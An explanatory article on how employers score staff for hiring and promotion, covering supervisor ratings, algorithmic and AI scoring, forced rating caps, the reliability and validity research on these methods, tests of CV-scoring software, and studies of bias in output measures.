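# Scoring employees by formula or algorithm: fairness and validity in hiring and promotion

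## What it means to score employees by formula or algorithm

Employers score employees when they use a number or grade to rate how well a person works, or is likely to work, and then use that rating to decide whom to hire, promote, pay more or dismiss. The rating is called a performance score. A manager may assign it by judgement, a formula may produce it, or a computer model may estimate it from past records. An algorithm is any fixed procedure for getting from inputs to a result, so a formula worked out by hand counts as one. For example, a firm that gives a test 60% of the weight and an interview 40% combines marks of 80 and 70 into a composite score of 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 70 = 76.

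Scoring employees is much older than AI. *The Paradox of Meritocracy in Organizations* (Castilla and Benard, 2010) cites a survey of 826 US firms by Dobbin, Schrage and Kalev, in which the share using performance evaluations rose from about 45% in 1971 to more than 95% in 2002. By then, scores often affected pay. The consultancy Hewitt Associates found merit pay plans at 90% of the large organisations it surveyed in 2002. Software has since taken over some of the scoring, and it can score every phone call or delivery where a manager used to write one review a year.

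### Six kinds of score

The most familiar kind of score is the supervisor's rating. In the US federal government, supervisors grade their staff against written expectations, on a scale that goes up to Level 5, and the grades affect promotions, awards, discipline and retention. In 2024, 43% of employees below the senior ranks got a 5, according to FedManager's *Federal Employee Performance Ratings Get Major Overhaul Under New OPM Rule*.

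Counting output replaces the supervisor's opinion with a tally. Walmart assigns tasks to its workers and tracks whether they complete them, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *Firms increasingly use AI to monitor and evaluate staff* (2026). Someone still has to choose what to count, even though counting looks objective.

At the ride-hailing company Uber, passengers rate each driver from one to five stars. Uber averages these ratings and can close the account of a driver whose average falls below a local minimum. Most Uber drivers are contractors rather than employees, but the method is the same when a bank or shop asks customers to rate its staff.

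The US armed forces score applicants with the Armed Forces Qualification Test. Its formula doubles the verbal score, adds the scores for arithmetic reasoning and mathematics knowledge, and converts the total into a percentile rank among young Americans. The choice to double the verbal score makes verbal ability half the total. Some firms have applicants play computer games instead. The software might record reaction times or the risks a player takes, and a formula converts these into a score.

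With a trained model, a program sets the weights instead of a person. It uses the records of past employees to find the weights that best reproduce how those employees turned out, then applies them to someone new. Kalff and Simbeck (2026), in *AI-Augmented Human Resource Management?*, interviewed the head of talent management at a pharmaceutical company, who described the purpose of AI there as "predicting and forecasting the development of an individual's career". Such systems take in past performance scores, so a supervisor's rating from three years ago can become an input to the model's forecast.

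A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can rate spoken or written work. Co-op Legal Services, a British firm that advises on wills and probate, uses an OpenAI system on calls between staff and customers. According to a whistleblower's account in *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls* (Rose, 2026), the system assesses more than 50 aspects of each call, awards a percentage, and gives managers pass and fail scores, which they use to analyse staff performance. The company replied that the technology lets it review every conversation and coach staff better, and that human judgement remains central. Burger King uses a language model called Patty more narrowly, to check whether drive-through workers say "please" and "thank you" (Wilkins, 2026, *Fast Food Companies Are Turning Restaurants Into AI Surveillance Panopticons*).

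### From a score to a decision

An employer still has to decide what follows from a score, and the simplest rule is a cut-off. *AI Is Monitoring and Scoring Fast-Food Workers' Every Move* (Waite, 2026) describes one at a Domino's store in North Texas, based on the account of Corrin Kearney, a delivery driver there. An app from the company Drivosity scores each trip from 0 to 100 on factors such as acceleration, braking, cornering and speed. The store expects drivers to stay above 85. Managers write up drivers who fall below that, and those drivers eventually lose access to the Domino's system. Neither company responded to requests for comment, so Kearney is the only source for the details of the rule.

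The same store displays the results on a leaderboard, which turns the scores into a ranking. If ten drivers all score above 85, a rule to write up anyone below 85 affects none of them, but a rule to write up the lowest two still affects two. Rankings suit promotion, where there are usually fewer places than good candidates. They can also be used to set ratings. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets personnel rules for US federal agencies, changed those rules in 2026, and its *Collective Bargaining Guidance Concerning the Final Rule on Performance Appraisal* treats comparing or ranking employees as an authorised way to decide an employee's rating.

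Under a forced distribution, the employer fixes in advance what share of staff may get each grade. Federal regulations used to prohibit this. In *Issuance of Regulations on Performance Appraisal*, Kupor (2026), OPM's director, announced that the prohibition would end on 6 August 2026 and argued that the new regulations would make distinctions between employees more meaningful. OPM then limited high ratings to 40% of employees, "a ceiling, not a target", according to Federal News Network's *OPM sets 40% cap on high performance ratings for federal employees* (2026). Newhouse reported in *$25,000 bonuses for top-performing feds?* (2026) that the limit covers the top two grades in fiscal 2026. OPM also lets an agency with five or more career senior executives rate at most 30% of them at Levels 4 and 5, unless the President waives the cap. Both limits are loose forced distributions, since they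 set only a maximum share for the top grades.

Under such a limit, an employee's grade depends on their colleagues' work as well as their own. Suppose 12 people in an office of 20 do work that deserves a high grade. If the 40% cap applied to that office alone, only eight could receive one, and the other four would get a lower grade for work of the same standard. The argument for the cap is that a promotion panel learns very little from a grade that 43% of people receive. But the cap hurts morale. Heckman (2026), in *IRS says it needs top performers*, reported that a division of the US tax agency had warned its staff against "deliberately choosing mediocrity" if they got lower ratings this year.

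Often the score goes to a manager as advice. IBM uses algorithms to recommend raises, and its managers reject fewer than 5% of the suggestions, according to a Warsaw Business Journal summary of a Polish press report. Managers may accept the suggestions because they are good, or because accepting them is easier than arguing. Either way, managers' discretion to depart from a score has little effect on the outcome if they hardly ever use it.

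### How common it is

The broadest figures on software used to manage employees come from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Its *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises a survey of over 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Japan and the United States. The underlying study, *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025), defines algorithmic management as the use of software, with or without AI, to automate some or all of the work human managers traditionally did.

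Tools that evaluate workers come closest to scoring. In the survey, these are tools for setting targets, rewarding good performance, sanctioning poor performance or keeping a leaderboard. About 90% of US managers said their firm had at least one such tool, compared with 11% in Japan and an average of 35% across the four European countries, which ranged from 27% in Italy to 40% in France. Across all the countries, tools for rewarding were more common than tools for sanctioning, at 23% and 14%.

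The figure of nine in ten US firms includes those whose software only sets sales targets, and the OECD attributes its high overall rates to this broad definition. The survey shows that most US firms use some software in evaluating staff, but not that nine in ten let a model do the grading.

Surveys with narrower questions show more uneven use. Desmarais (2025), in *1 in 4 European workplaces make decisions with algorithms and AI*, reported that a quarter of workplaces in Europe used algorithms and AI to make decisions affecting employees' working lives. Kalff and Simbeck surveyed 410 human resources managers in Germany in February 2025. The managers mentioned performance evaluation among the most common uses of AI, but more than a fifth said their department used no AI tools, and respondents generally saw little use of predictive models. Adoption is much more widespread in call centres. Pannini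 and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, found that 81.3% of their respondents in British telecoms and finance call centres faced constant voice recording, typically with software that infers a speaker's mood (sentiment analysis).

### Hiring and promotion

An employer who is hiring has to judge strangers from a CV and perhaps a test and an interview. It finds out how well someone works only after hiring them, and it never finds out how well the applicants it rejected would have worked.

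Employers have much more data for promotion than for hiring, including years of ratings and output counts, but those records describe the employee's old job. At Kearney's store, a driver captain has to write up other drivers, and a record of smooth braking is weak evidence of who would do that well. Some employers therefore ask managers for a potential rating, a grade for how well an employee would do in a higher job. This adds information that the track record lacks, but it relies on a guess about work that nobody has yet seen the employee do.

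The file also depends on the work managers have assigned. An employee who was never given a project to lead will have no project leadership on file, regardless of ability. Tarquinii (2026), a former federal head of human resources, argues in *OPM is ending a promotion rule, but agencies still have work to do* that managers should pay closer attention to who gets the assignments that make people competitive for promotion.

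### The basic quantities

Researchers who study selection use "predictor" for the information available before a decision and "criterion" for the measure of job performance that it should forecast. The same number can serve as either. When a firm checks its hiring test against later supervisor ratings, the ratings are the criterion. If it then promotes people based on those ratings, they become the predictor.

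Correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of numbers move together. It runs from −1 through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (a perfect one). Here are five invented call-centre workers:

| Worker | Test score when hired (predictor) | Problems solved per hour (criterion) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 5 |
| D | 8 | 4 |
| E | 10 | 6 |

The average test score is 6, and the average number of problems solved is 4. To calculate r, we first multiply each worker's distance from the test average by their distance from the average for problems solved. For A, this gives −4 × −1 = 4, and the products for all five workers add up to 16. The squared distances add up to 40 for the test and 10 for problems solved, so r = 16 / √(40 × 10) = 0.8. This is a very strong relation, far stronger than is usual for hiring tests, but B still scored higher than A on the test and solved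 fewer problems. Validity concerns whether a score captures what the employer uses it for, while reliability concerns whether repeated measurements of the same person agree.

Comparing groups requires two more quantities. A protected group is a set of people who share a trait on which the law forbids discrimination, such as race, sex, age or disability. Suppose 100 applicants under 40 and 100 aged 40 or over take a test. The younger applicants average 55 and the older ones 50. In both groups the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 10 points, so about two thirds of people score within 10 points of their group's average. The standardised difference, d, is the gap in averages divided by the standard deviation, which here is (55 − 50) / 10 = 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers compare gaps on tests with different scales.

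If the employer hires everyone who scores 60 or more, and the scores follow a bell curve, about 31 of the younger applicants and 16 of the older ones are hired. Those shares, 31% and 16%, are the groups' selection rates. A gap of half a standard deviation in average score is enough to make the older applicants about half as likely to be hired as the younger ones. Lawyers call it adverse impact when a protected group's selection rate is substantially lower, whatever the employer intended.

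Neither d nor the selection rates show why the gap exists. The older applicants might do the job less well, or the test might require something that the job does not. To distinguish these explanations, the employer needs an unbiased criterion, meaning a measure of job performance.

### What people mean by unfair

Workers and their advocates call scores unfair for different reasons, which they often combine. *Fast Company*, a November 2026 notice of press coverage from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, quotes EPIC lawyer Mayu Tobin-Miyaji. Tobin-Miyaji called the scoring of workers' warmth or friendliness "sort of pseudoscience" and said it might penalise people for their accents or disabilities. The first objection is about accuracy, because it means the score does not measure what it is supposed to measure. The second is about bias between groups, and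 it would still apply even if the scores were right about most people.

An inaccurate score can hurt all groups equally. Kearney told Waite that the Drivosity app can dock points for braking suddenly to avoid a collision, or for accelerating hard to merge onto a highway. These errors don't single out a protected group. In the extreme case of promotion by lottery, an employer would select every group at about the same rate but learn nothing about anyone's work.

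A separate complaint is that nobody can explain the decision. Pannini and Benassi found call-centre workers whose scores had dropped without explanation and who could not see the criteria. Union representatives said sentiment scores could change variable pay by up to 40%. Even if such a score were accurate and even-handed, the worker would have no way to check it or to improve. Openness does not remove bias, however. A published formula that deducts points for career breaks is easy to follow, but it will lower women's scores more than men's wherever women take more of the parental leave.

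In the OECD survey, 27% of managers who use these tools said they could not follow the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations, and 28% said it was unclear who would be accountable for a wrong one. US managers commonly believed that the tools reduce bias in decisions, while managers in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or an increase. These are impressions, and managers who never compare selection rates have little evidence for them.

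## What a performance score measures and how accurately

Comparing selection rates can show managers whether some groups fare worse under their software, but not whether the scores measure anyone's work accurately. Accuracy depends on what goes into a score and how much of it is noise.

A measure of job performance, called a criterion, can be deficient, meaning it leaves out part of the job, or contaminated, meaning it includes something other than performance. Calls per hour is a deficient criterion for call centre agents because it leaves out whether they solved the caller's problem. It is also contaminated if some agents get harder calls than others, since it then partly measures luck. Adding a customer rating would make the criterion less deficient, but it would also add contamination from the customer's mood.

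An employer needs a full list of what a job includes to know what a performance measure leaves out, and researchers have found such a list hard to draw up. *Perspectives on Models of Job Performance* (Viswesvaran and Ones, 2000) describes an approach borrowed from the study of personality. Psychologists had listed personality traits by collecting all the adjectives in the dictionary, on the theory that there is a word for every difference between people that matters in practice. Viswesvaran proposed listing the parts of job performance in a similar way.

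Current definitions of job performance usually have at least three parts, according to *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Task performance is the work in the job description, citizenship includes helping colleagues, and counterproductive behaviour includes theft. But studies of "overall performance" often don't specify which of these they measured. Some report only that performance was a composite of eight items, and others asked supervisors for a single overall grade without telling them what to count.

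A performance measure can also capture the wrong kind of effort. In the 1980s the US Army had soldiers carry out set tasks, such as fixing a broken radio, while a trained observer ticked off each step. These tests measured what soldiers could do when trying hard for a short time, but not how hard they worked on an ordinary day, which may matter more to a commander.

### Grading staff on their use of AI

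In 2026 some employers, including the cybersecurity company Mimecast, began grading staff on their use of AI. For *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them*, Stoller (2026) interviewed Tim Seamans, Mimecast's vice president of AI acceleration. Mimecast's managers now consider AI use in performance reviews, and about half of its employees have set themselves goals such as earning a certificate in AI or learning to build a team of AI agents. Employees who don't adopt what Seamans calls an "AI-native mindset" would tend to be graded as under-delivering.

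A grade for using AI measures how employees do their work and leaves out the quality of what they produce. A programmer who writes excellent code with little help from AI could score lower than one who uses it heavily and passes on its mistakes. Usage is also easy to inflate. Software companies measure it in tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, and anyone can use up tokens by asking for summaries that nobody needs.

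Seamans told Stoller that Mimecast rewards people only for "the value they create", not for how much they use AI or how much time it saves them. That rule removes the most obvious incentive to waste tokens. But Mimecast's AI agents send managers regular reports on each employee's AI use and token efficiency. Because value is hard to judge, managers may well rely on these precise usage figures instead.

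Mimecast also ties bonuses partly to company results, and Seamans says the targets are almost impossible to meet for people who don't rethink their work around AI. If so, a good measure of each employee's results would already identify those who had adapted. Grading AI use as well would mainly penalise people who got the same results another way. The best argument for grading AI use anyway is that results take time to appear, and AI use might show this year who is learning skills the company will need next year.

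Making AI use visible can also lead people to work worse. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) reports this effect from a field experiment in which 450 US freelancers sorted images into categories. Workers gave a first answer, saw an AI's recommendation, and could then switch. A human resources specialist reviewed the results to help decide which 30% of workers would get a second job at double the pay. Almog told all the workers that the specialist had been instructed to judge only how accurate each worker would be if they did the same AI-assisted task again.

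The specialist saw only the final accuracy of some workers, but for others also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Workers who knew that the specialist could see their switching rate switched in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% for the other workers. They were also less accurate, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%. Telling them that the specialist knew of their strong track record made no difference.

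The workers had some reason to worry. Almog later rehired some of them to rate other workers, and paid them according to how accurate their eventual partner was. They still marked people down for relying on AI, and three extra switches to the AI's answer lowered a worker's rating slightly more than one wrong answer did. At Mimecast the pressure is to use AI, so staff are more likely to overuse it than to avoid it. In both cases, the measure gives people a reason to change how they work that is unrelated to doing it well.

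### Building a composite score

Employers often deal with a deficient measure by combining it with others. Suppose a firm wants to promote one of two people, using their output and their supervisor's rating. It first puts both measures on the same scale by subtracting each measure's average for all staff and dividing by its standard deviation. A result of +1.5 means one and a half standard deviations above average. The firm then weights each person's two results and adds them.

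| Candidate | Output | Supervisor rating | Composite, 70% output and 30% rating | Composite, 30% output and 70% rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.5 | −0.5 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| B | +0.2 | +1.0 | 0.44 | 0.76 |

With 70% of the weight on output, A's composite is 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × (−0.5) = 0.90, and A gets the job. If the weights are reversed, B gets it. A ranks first only if output has more than about 54% of the weight, so an equal split favours B, by 0.60 to 0.50. The candidates' work is the same under either formula, so the firm's choice of weights determines who gets the job. The firm can defend that choice only by saying what the new job requires.

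Firms that skip the first step, putting the measures on the same scale, often end up with weights they did not choose. Suppose staff handle 200 cases a month on average, with a standard deviation of 40, while supervisors rate them from 1 to 5, with an average of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A has then handled 260 cases and has a rating of 3.25. B has handled 208 and has a rating of 4. The firm believes that the rating matters most, so it gives 30% of the weight to cases and 70% to ratings, and applies these to the raw numbers:

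- A: 0.3 × 260 + 0.7 × 3.25 = 80.3
- B: 0.3 × 208 + 0.7 × 4 = 65.2

A now scores much higher than B, although the same weights favoured B before. Each measure's influence depends on its weight multiplied by its spread, which is 0.3 × 40 = 12 for cases and 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 for ratings, so the case count has 97% of the effective weight.

Even when everything is marked out of 100, a component's influence on the final score depends on how widely its marks vary as well as on its official weight. If interviewers give nearly every applicant between 68 and 72, while test marks run from 30 to 95, the test will decide almost every case even if the interview officially counts for half. Likewise, if supervisors give most of their staff the same grade, the other parts of the formula will largely decide the outcome.

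### How far two supervisors agree

Researchers usually test the reliability of ratings by having two supervisors rate the same employees separately and then correlating the results. *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt, 1996) pooled studies of this kind and found an average correlation of 0.52 for overall performance. If ratings follow a bell curve, that correlation means an employee whom one supervisor puts in the top half has about a 67% chance of being in the other's top half, compared with 50% if both rated at random.

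Viswesvaran and colleagues also found that when a supervisor rates the same employee twice, the two ratings agree more than ratings from different supervisors do. So supervisors disagree partly because they hold different and fairly settled views of their staff, not just because of carelessness or a bad day.

*An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (Zhou, Sackett and colleagues, 2024), a newer and larger analysis, found a higher correlation of 0.65 between supervisors' ratings, which raises the 67% to about 73%. It used 132 samples and a method that stops a few very large studies from dominating the average. Agreement was lower on managers (0.57) than on other staff (0.68), which is a problem for promotion decisions because ratings are least reliable for the jobs people get promoted into. Zhou and colleagues advise against using a single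 figure for all jobs.

*Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings* (Scullen, Mount and Goff, 2000) examines why ratings differ, using two data sets that each cover over 2,000 managers. Seven people rated each manager: two bosses, two peers, two subordinates and the manager themselves. Raters' individual habits accounted for 62% of the variance in one data set and 53% in the other. (Variance, the square of the standard deviation, measures how much scores differ.) The managers' actual performance accounted for only 21% and 25%, and most of the rest was random error.

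These ratings were for staff development, and a boss who has to defend a grade in a pay review might be more careful. But Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, in *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, got a similar result with ratings from supervisors alone. Rater effects made up more than 49% of the variance, and the employee's general performance more than 27%. Specific dimensions, such as teamwork or communication, added between 1% and 11%. An appraisal form with ten separate grades may therefore record little more than one overall impression. The psychologist Edward Thorndike made a similar complaint about rating forms in 1920.

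Researchers disagree about whether differences between raters are errors. Some, including Schmidt, treat them all as error. Others point out that supervisors see different parts of an employee's work. In an example from Jackson and colleagues, one supervisor knows an employee from client meetings and another from logistics work. If the employee is better with clients, the two ratings can differ and both be correct. Lance, Hoffman and colleagues (2008) similarly argue in *Rater source factors represent important subcomponents of the criterion construct space* that bosses, peers and subordinates may have equally valid views of a person.

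Jackson and colleagues calculated that ratings would look considerably more reliable if even a moderate part of these differences were real information. But they had to estimate that part from research on assessment centres, where trained assessors watch candidates do exercises that simulate a job. No one has measured it directly for ordinary supervisors. The dispute makes little difference to an employee with only one supervisor, whose grade depends heavily on who that supervisor is, whether ratings differ because of error or because each supervisor sees only part of the work. This can happen without prejudice, since a supervisor can be equally harsh to everyone.

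Averaging ratings from several supervisors makes a score more reliable. If a single supervisor's ratings have a reliability of 0.52, the average of two supervisors reaches 0.68 and the average of four reaches 0.81, provided they judge independently. Few office workers, though, have four supervisors who know their work. Jackson and colleagues also cite provisional estimates of around 0.8 in fields such as healthcare, where two raters watch the same person at the same time.

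### How well scores predict performance

A score can be perfectly reliable and still useless. An employer could measure applicants' height to the millimetre and get the same answer every time, but height has no validity for hiring accountants because it doesn't predict who will be good at the job. Researchers usually calculate the validity of a hiring method as the correlation between applicants' scores and supervisors' later ratings of their work.

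That raw correlation is too low for two reasons. The first is noise in the ratings. A test might predict real performance quite well and still correlate weakly with an inconsistent supervisor's ratings. To correct for this, researchers divide the correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. A raw correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.35 if the reliability is 0.52, but only 0.31 if it is 0.65. Evidence that supervisors agree more closely therefore lowers the estimated validity of hiring tests, because noise explains less of their weak results. The correction cannot remove contamination. If most supervisors overrate confident talkers, an interview that rewards confident talkers will look valid.

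The other reason is range restriction. Employers can only check the later performance of people they hired, whose scores vary less than those of all the applicants. In the earlier example of five call-centre workers, test scores and problems solved had a correlation of 0.8. If the firm had hired only the three with the highest test scores, the correlation among them would have been 0.5, even though the test was just as good.

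For two decades the standard summary of how well hiring methods predict job performance came from Schmidt and Hunter (1998), who corrected their estimates for range restriction and for unreliable performance ratings. They estimated a correlation of 0.51 between job performance and scores on cognitive ability tests, which measure general reasoning, and treated these tests as the central predictor. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) argued that such summaries had corrected far too much for range restriction.

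Their argument depends on how researchers carry out validity studies. In a predictive study, applicants take the test and researchers check their performance later. If the employer hired the top half on that test, the spread of scores among those hired is only 0.6 of the spread among all applicants, so the raw correlation between scores and performance needs a large correction. In a concurrent study, current employees take the test. The firm hired them some other way, perhaps by interview, and this narrows the spread of their test scores only to the extent that the two methods favor the same people. Even if the methods correlate at 0.5, about the highest figure Sackett and colleagues could find, hiring the top half by interview leaves over 0.9 of the spread. A raw correlation of 0.25 should be corrected to about 0.40 in the predictive case, but only to about 0.27 in the concurrent one.

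About 80% of the studies were concurrent, but only predictive studies have the applicant data needed to calculate a correction. Researchers had therefore applied the large correction from predictive studies to the concurrent ones too. Sackett and colleagues admitted that they had done this themselves and taught it to their students. They concluded that hiring methods are still valid, but less so than they had thought.

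The table gives the old and revised estimates for some common methods. The last column converts the revised estimates into a form that's easier to picture, assuming scores and performance both follow a bell curve.

| Method | Schmidt and Hunter (1998) | Sackett and colleagues' revision | People in the top half on the score who are also in the top half on performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same questions and marking for everyone) | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
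| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample (doing a piece of the job) | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |

At a correlation of about 0.3, 60 of every 100 people in the top half on the score are also in the top half on performance. Of every 100 people in the bottom half on the score, 40 would have performed in the top half. The score is still useful to an employer that hires thousands, because hiring from the top half raises the average performance of new staff by about a quarter of a standard deviation compared with hiring at random. But it is weak evidence about any one applicant, and a small difference between two applicants' scores does not reliably show which of them would perform better.

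Validity also varies widely around these averages. For structured interviews, it mostly falls between 0.18 and 0.66, depending on the study. In the 2023 paper, Sackett and colleagues suggest that this is partly because some organisations design their methods carefully and others take shortcuts. A firm that buys or writes its own interview therefore can't assume that it will achieve the average validity of 0.42.

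Some researchers dispute the revision. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation Against Correcting*, identified conditions in which range restriction matters in concurrent studies too. Sackett and colleagues agreed that this can happen, but only if the firm originally hired on a measure that correlates above 0.7 with the new test and took no more than about one applicant in ten. They think such cases are too rare to affect the averages. Ones and Viswesvaran, in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, defended correcting concurrent studies in general. Sackett and colleagues called this critique "particularly strong" in *A reply to commentaries on revisiting the design of selection systems*, but kept their position, which they said follows from the standard formulas.

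Much of this depends on how the firms in those old studies hired their staff, and usually nobody wrote that down. If many of them had used an ability test, the old corrections were closer to right. *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability Validity* (Steel and Fariborzi, 2024) found that estimates for ability tests were too high for a different reason. Researchers had compared employees with the whole national population, when they should have used the people who apply for such jobs locally. The dispute continues. *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025), which Oh, Ones and Viswesvaran co-wrote, supports the continued use of these tests.

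For ability tests, the lower figures look safer, whoever is right about the formulas. Sackett and colleagues report that Griebe and colleagues analyzed 113 studies from this century and found a raw correlation of 0.16 between ability and job performance. Griebe and colleagues correct this to 0.23, but even a correction that doubled the raw figure would give only 0.32, far below the old 0.51. They suggest that what counts as job performance has changed. The older studies came mostly from manufacturing, where performance meant how much workers made and how well, while jobs now involve more teamwork, which depends less on reasoning ability.

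A combination of methods predicts performance better than any single method. Sackett and colleagues calculated the best weights for a composite of six: an ability test, a structured interview, an integrity test, a measure of conscientiousness, a questionnaire about the applicant's past, and a test of judgement in work situations. With the revised figures, the composite has a validity of 0.61, which means that about 71% of people who score in the top half on it are also in the top half on performance. The ability test now has the fourth-largest weight, down from the largest under the old figures. Dropping it lowers the composite's validity by 0.05, compared with 0.20 before. This also changes the trade-off between validity and diversity, which Berry, Lievens and colleagues re-examine in *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix*.

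All of these figures are for older methods. Sackett and colleagues wrote in 2023 that there was not yet a body of evidence comparing these methods with games, automated video interviews and software that scores essays.

### Whether CV scorers give the same CV the same score

Anyone can check whether a newer tool scores consistently. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, reports in *Key findings how are employers automating their recruitment processes* that employers tend to use automated tools early in hiring, to score and rank CVs before an applicant has dealt with a person. An inconsistent score at that stage can end an application before anyone has read it.

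The campaign group Privacy International tested two such products, Manatal and Talenteria, in January and February 2026 (*Humanless Resources*, 2026). It signed up for free trials as an employer. According to its *Technical Annex* (2026), it posted ten identical advertisements for a legal officer and ten for a technologist, using its own past job descriptions. Two staff members then applied to them repeatedly with the same CVs.

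On Talenteria, the same legal CV scored from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10, and the same technologist CV from 1.9 to 3.3. Scores also varied when the testers sent one CV ten times to a single advertisement. Manatal was more consistent and gave one CV 28% most of the time, but it gave another CV both 55% and 78% for identical applications.

Whether a range of 1.7 points matters depends on how much real applicants differ. Noise of that size will rarely change who gets an interview if applicants' scores run from 2 to 9, but it often will if most of them score between 5 and 8. The test used too few CVs to settle this, since a proper estimate of reliability needs many different applicants. It did show that noise can change the outcome near a cut-off. When the testers told Talenteria to reject anyone below 6, two of the ten identical legal applications fell below the line.

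Talenteria also applied its rejection rule inconsistently. It rejected two technologist applications that scored 2.83 but not others with the same score, and it left three legal applications unsorted, including one that scored 7.

The group also tried Talenteria's automated video interviews, in which an AI asks questions and scores the answers. The testers repeated the same scripted answers in 16 sessions, and scores for the legal job ranged from 4.9 to 6.0. This is weaker evidence because the interviews were not quite identical. The AI asked different follow-up questions each time, and in some sessions it repeated a question or stalled. The testers answered every follow-up by saying they would have to get back to it.

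Averaging repeated tests would reduce this kind of noise but not contamination, which the testers also found signs of. They asked ChatGPT to write CVs from the job advertisement and a list of each tester's previous jobs. Both products scored these above the CVs the testers had written themselves, even though ChatGPT had left in placeholders such as "[Degree, subject, institution – if applicable]". Privacy International suspects that the software was matching keywords. If so, part of the score measures how closely an applicant copies the advertisement's wording.

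Manatal did not respond to the findings. Talenteria (2026) accepted that a CV that echoes an advertisement's wording may look like a better match, but denied favouring CVs written by AI. It also accepted that its scores may vary somewhat, but pointed out that qualified human reviewers sometimes weigh the same CV differently too. That is a fair point, since supervisors often disagree even about people they have worked with for years. But a fault in widely used software can affect applicants at every firm that uses it, not only those whose CVs are read by one harsh reviewer.

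Talenteria added that the tests used OpenAI models from the GPT-4 generation. It has since moved to the GPT-5 family, draws more specific criteria from each job description, and lets recruiters replace the AI's score with their own. These changes may well have made the scores steadier, but the company gave no repeat-test figures. Talenteria also releases a new version about once a month. If an update arrives while a job is still open, early and late applicants with the same CV could get different scores, even if each version scores consistently.

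## Output counts when workers do not have equal conditions

Two supervisors may grade the same cashier differently, but a till counts the items she scans the same way whoever is on duty. Counted output therefore seems unbiased. This argument assumes that the count is accurate, that the workers had the same chance to produce, and that the count covers the work that matters. If all three assumptions hold, a gap between two groups' average output is a gap in how well they work.

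Accuracy is usually the easiest of these to check. The other two depend on how managers hand out work, which the count doesn't record.

### The accounts that stockbrokers received

Madden (2012), in *Performance-Support Bias and the Gender Pay Gap among Stockbrokers*, studied about 17,200 brokers at two large US firms in 1995. After two years of training, the brokers earned only commission, under a formula that managers could not change. The law required the firms to record every trade, so the count of output was about as accurate as a count can be. Yet the median woman earned 18.4% less than the median man at one firm and 20% less at the other. Among brokers with similar experience, the gap was still about 12% to 18%.

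The firms argued that women sold less, while the women who sued them argued that managers gave them worse opportunities to sell. Madden tested the women's claim with the accounts of 2,752 brokers who left for jobs elsewhere that year, because managers had to pass those accounts to other brokers immediately. At both firms, accounts that had earned more commission the year before were less likely to go to a woman. At the firm that Madden calls Melburn, women were also less likely to receive any accounts at all (54.8% did, compared with 59.3% of men). The accounts women got there tended to be large ones whose owners seldom traded, and these earn a broker little.

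Madden then compared what each account earned in 1996, under its new broker, with what it had earned in 1994, before the move. At the other firm, Jones, accounts transferred to women earned 50.0% of their earlier commissions and those transferred to men earned 51.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both figures are low partly because many clients left with their old broker. At Melburn, women matched or beat the previous broker on 66% of their accounts and men on 63.2%. Melburn had been more selective about which women received accounts, which may explain the women's small lead.

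Madden was an expert witness for the women and could publish only the analyses that had come out in court. Managers didn't assign accounts at random, and they may have steered clients who disliked dealing with women towards men. That would hide some customer prejudice, although neither firm claimed that customers discriminated. A broker's income also depends on many accounts besides the transferred ones, so the study doesn't show how much of the pay gap these assignments caused. It does give good reason to reject the premise of equal chances, because the commission figures, though exact, partly measured what managers had handed out.

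### Cashiers on days with biased managers

Workers with the same equipment and customers can still have unequal chances to produce. Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017), in *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, followed 204 new cashiers at 34 French supermarkets over 4,371 working days. A computer set their shifts, so they couldn't choose their managers. The managers took an implicit association test, which measures how fast people sort words on a screen. Managers received a higher bias score if they sorted faster when North African names shared a side of the screen with words like "incompetent" than when French names did.

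Biased managers might manage all cashiers badly. To account for this, Glover and colleagues looked at how each cashier's work changed from one manager to another, then compared the changes for minority cashiers (those with North African or sub-Saharan African names) with those for everyone else. The table shows the extra change for minority cashiers when the manager's bias score was one standard deviation higher.

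| Measure | Average for all cashiers | Extra change for minority cashiers |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | 1.6% of days | +1.0 percentage point |
| Items scanned per minute | 18.5 | −0.28 |
| Seconds between customers | 28.7 | +1.2 |
| Minutes worked beyond the schedule | about 0 | −3.3 |

The effects on speed are small, but absence is one of the few grounds for dismissing a new cashier. Stores also post everyone's scanning speed in the break room each week, and performance partly determines which 30% to 40% of cashiers get another contract.

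The biased managers don't seem to have been openly hostile. Minority cashiers did not report that these managers disliked them, and the managers assigned them less cleaning, the task cashiers like least. Glover and colleagues think biased managers mostly interacted less with minority cashiers, who then put in less effort. The direct evidence for this is thin. It comes from a later survey that half the workers answered, in which minority cashiers were slightly less likely to remember a biased manager.

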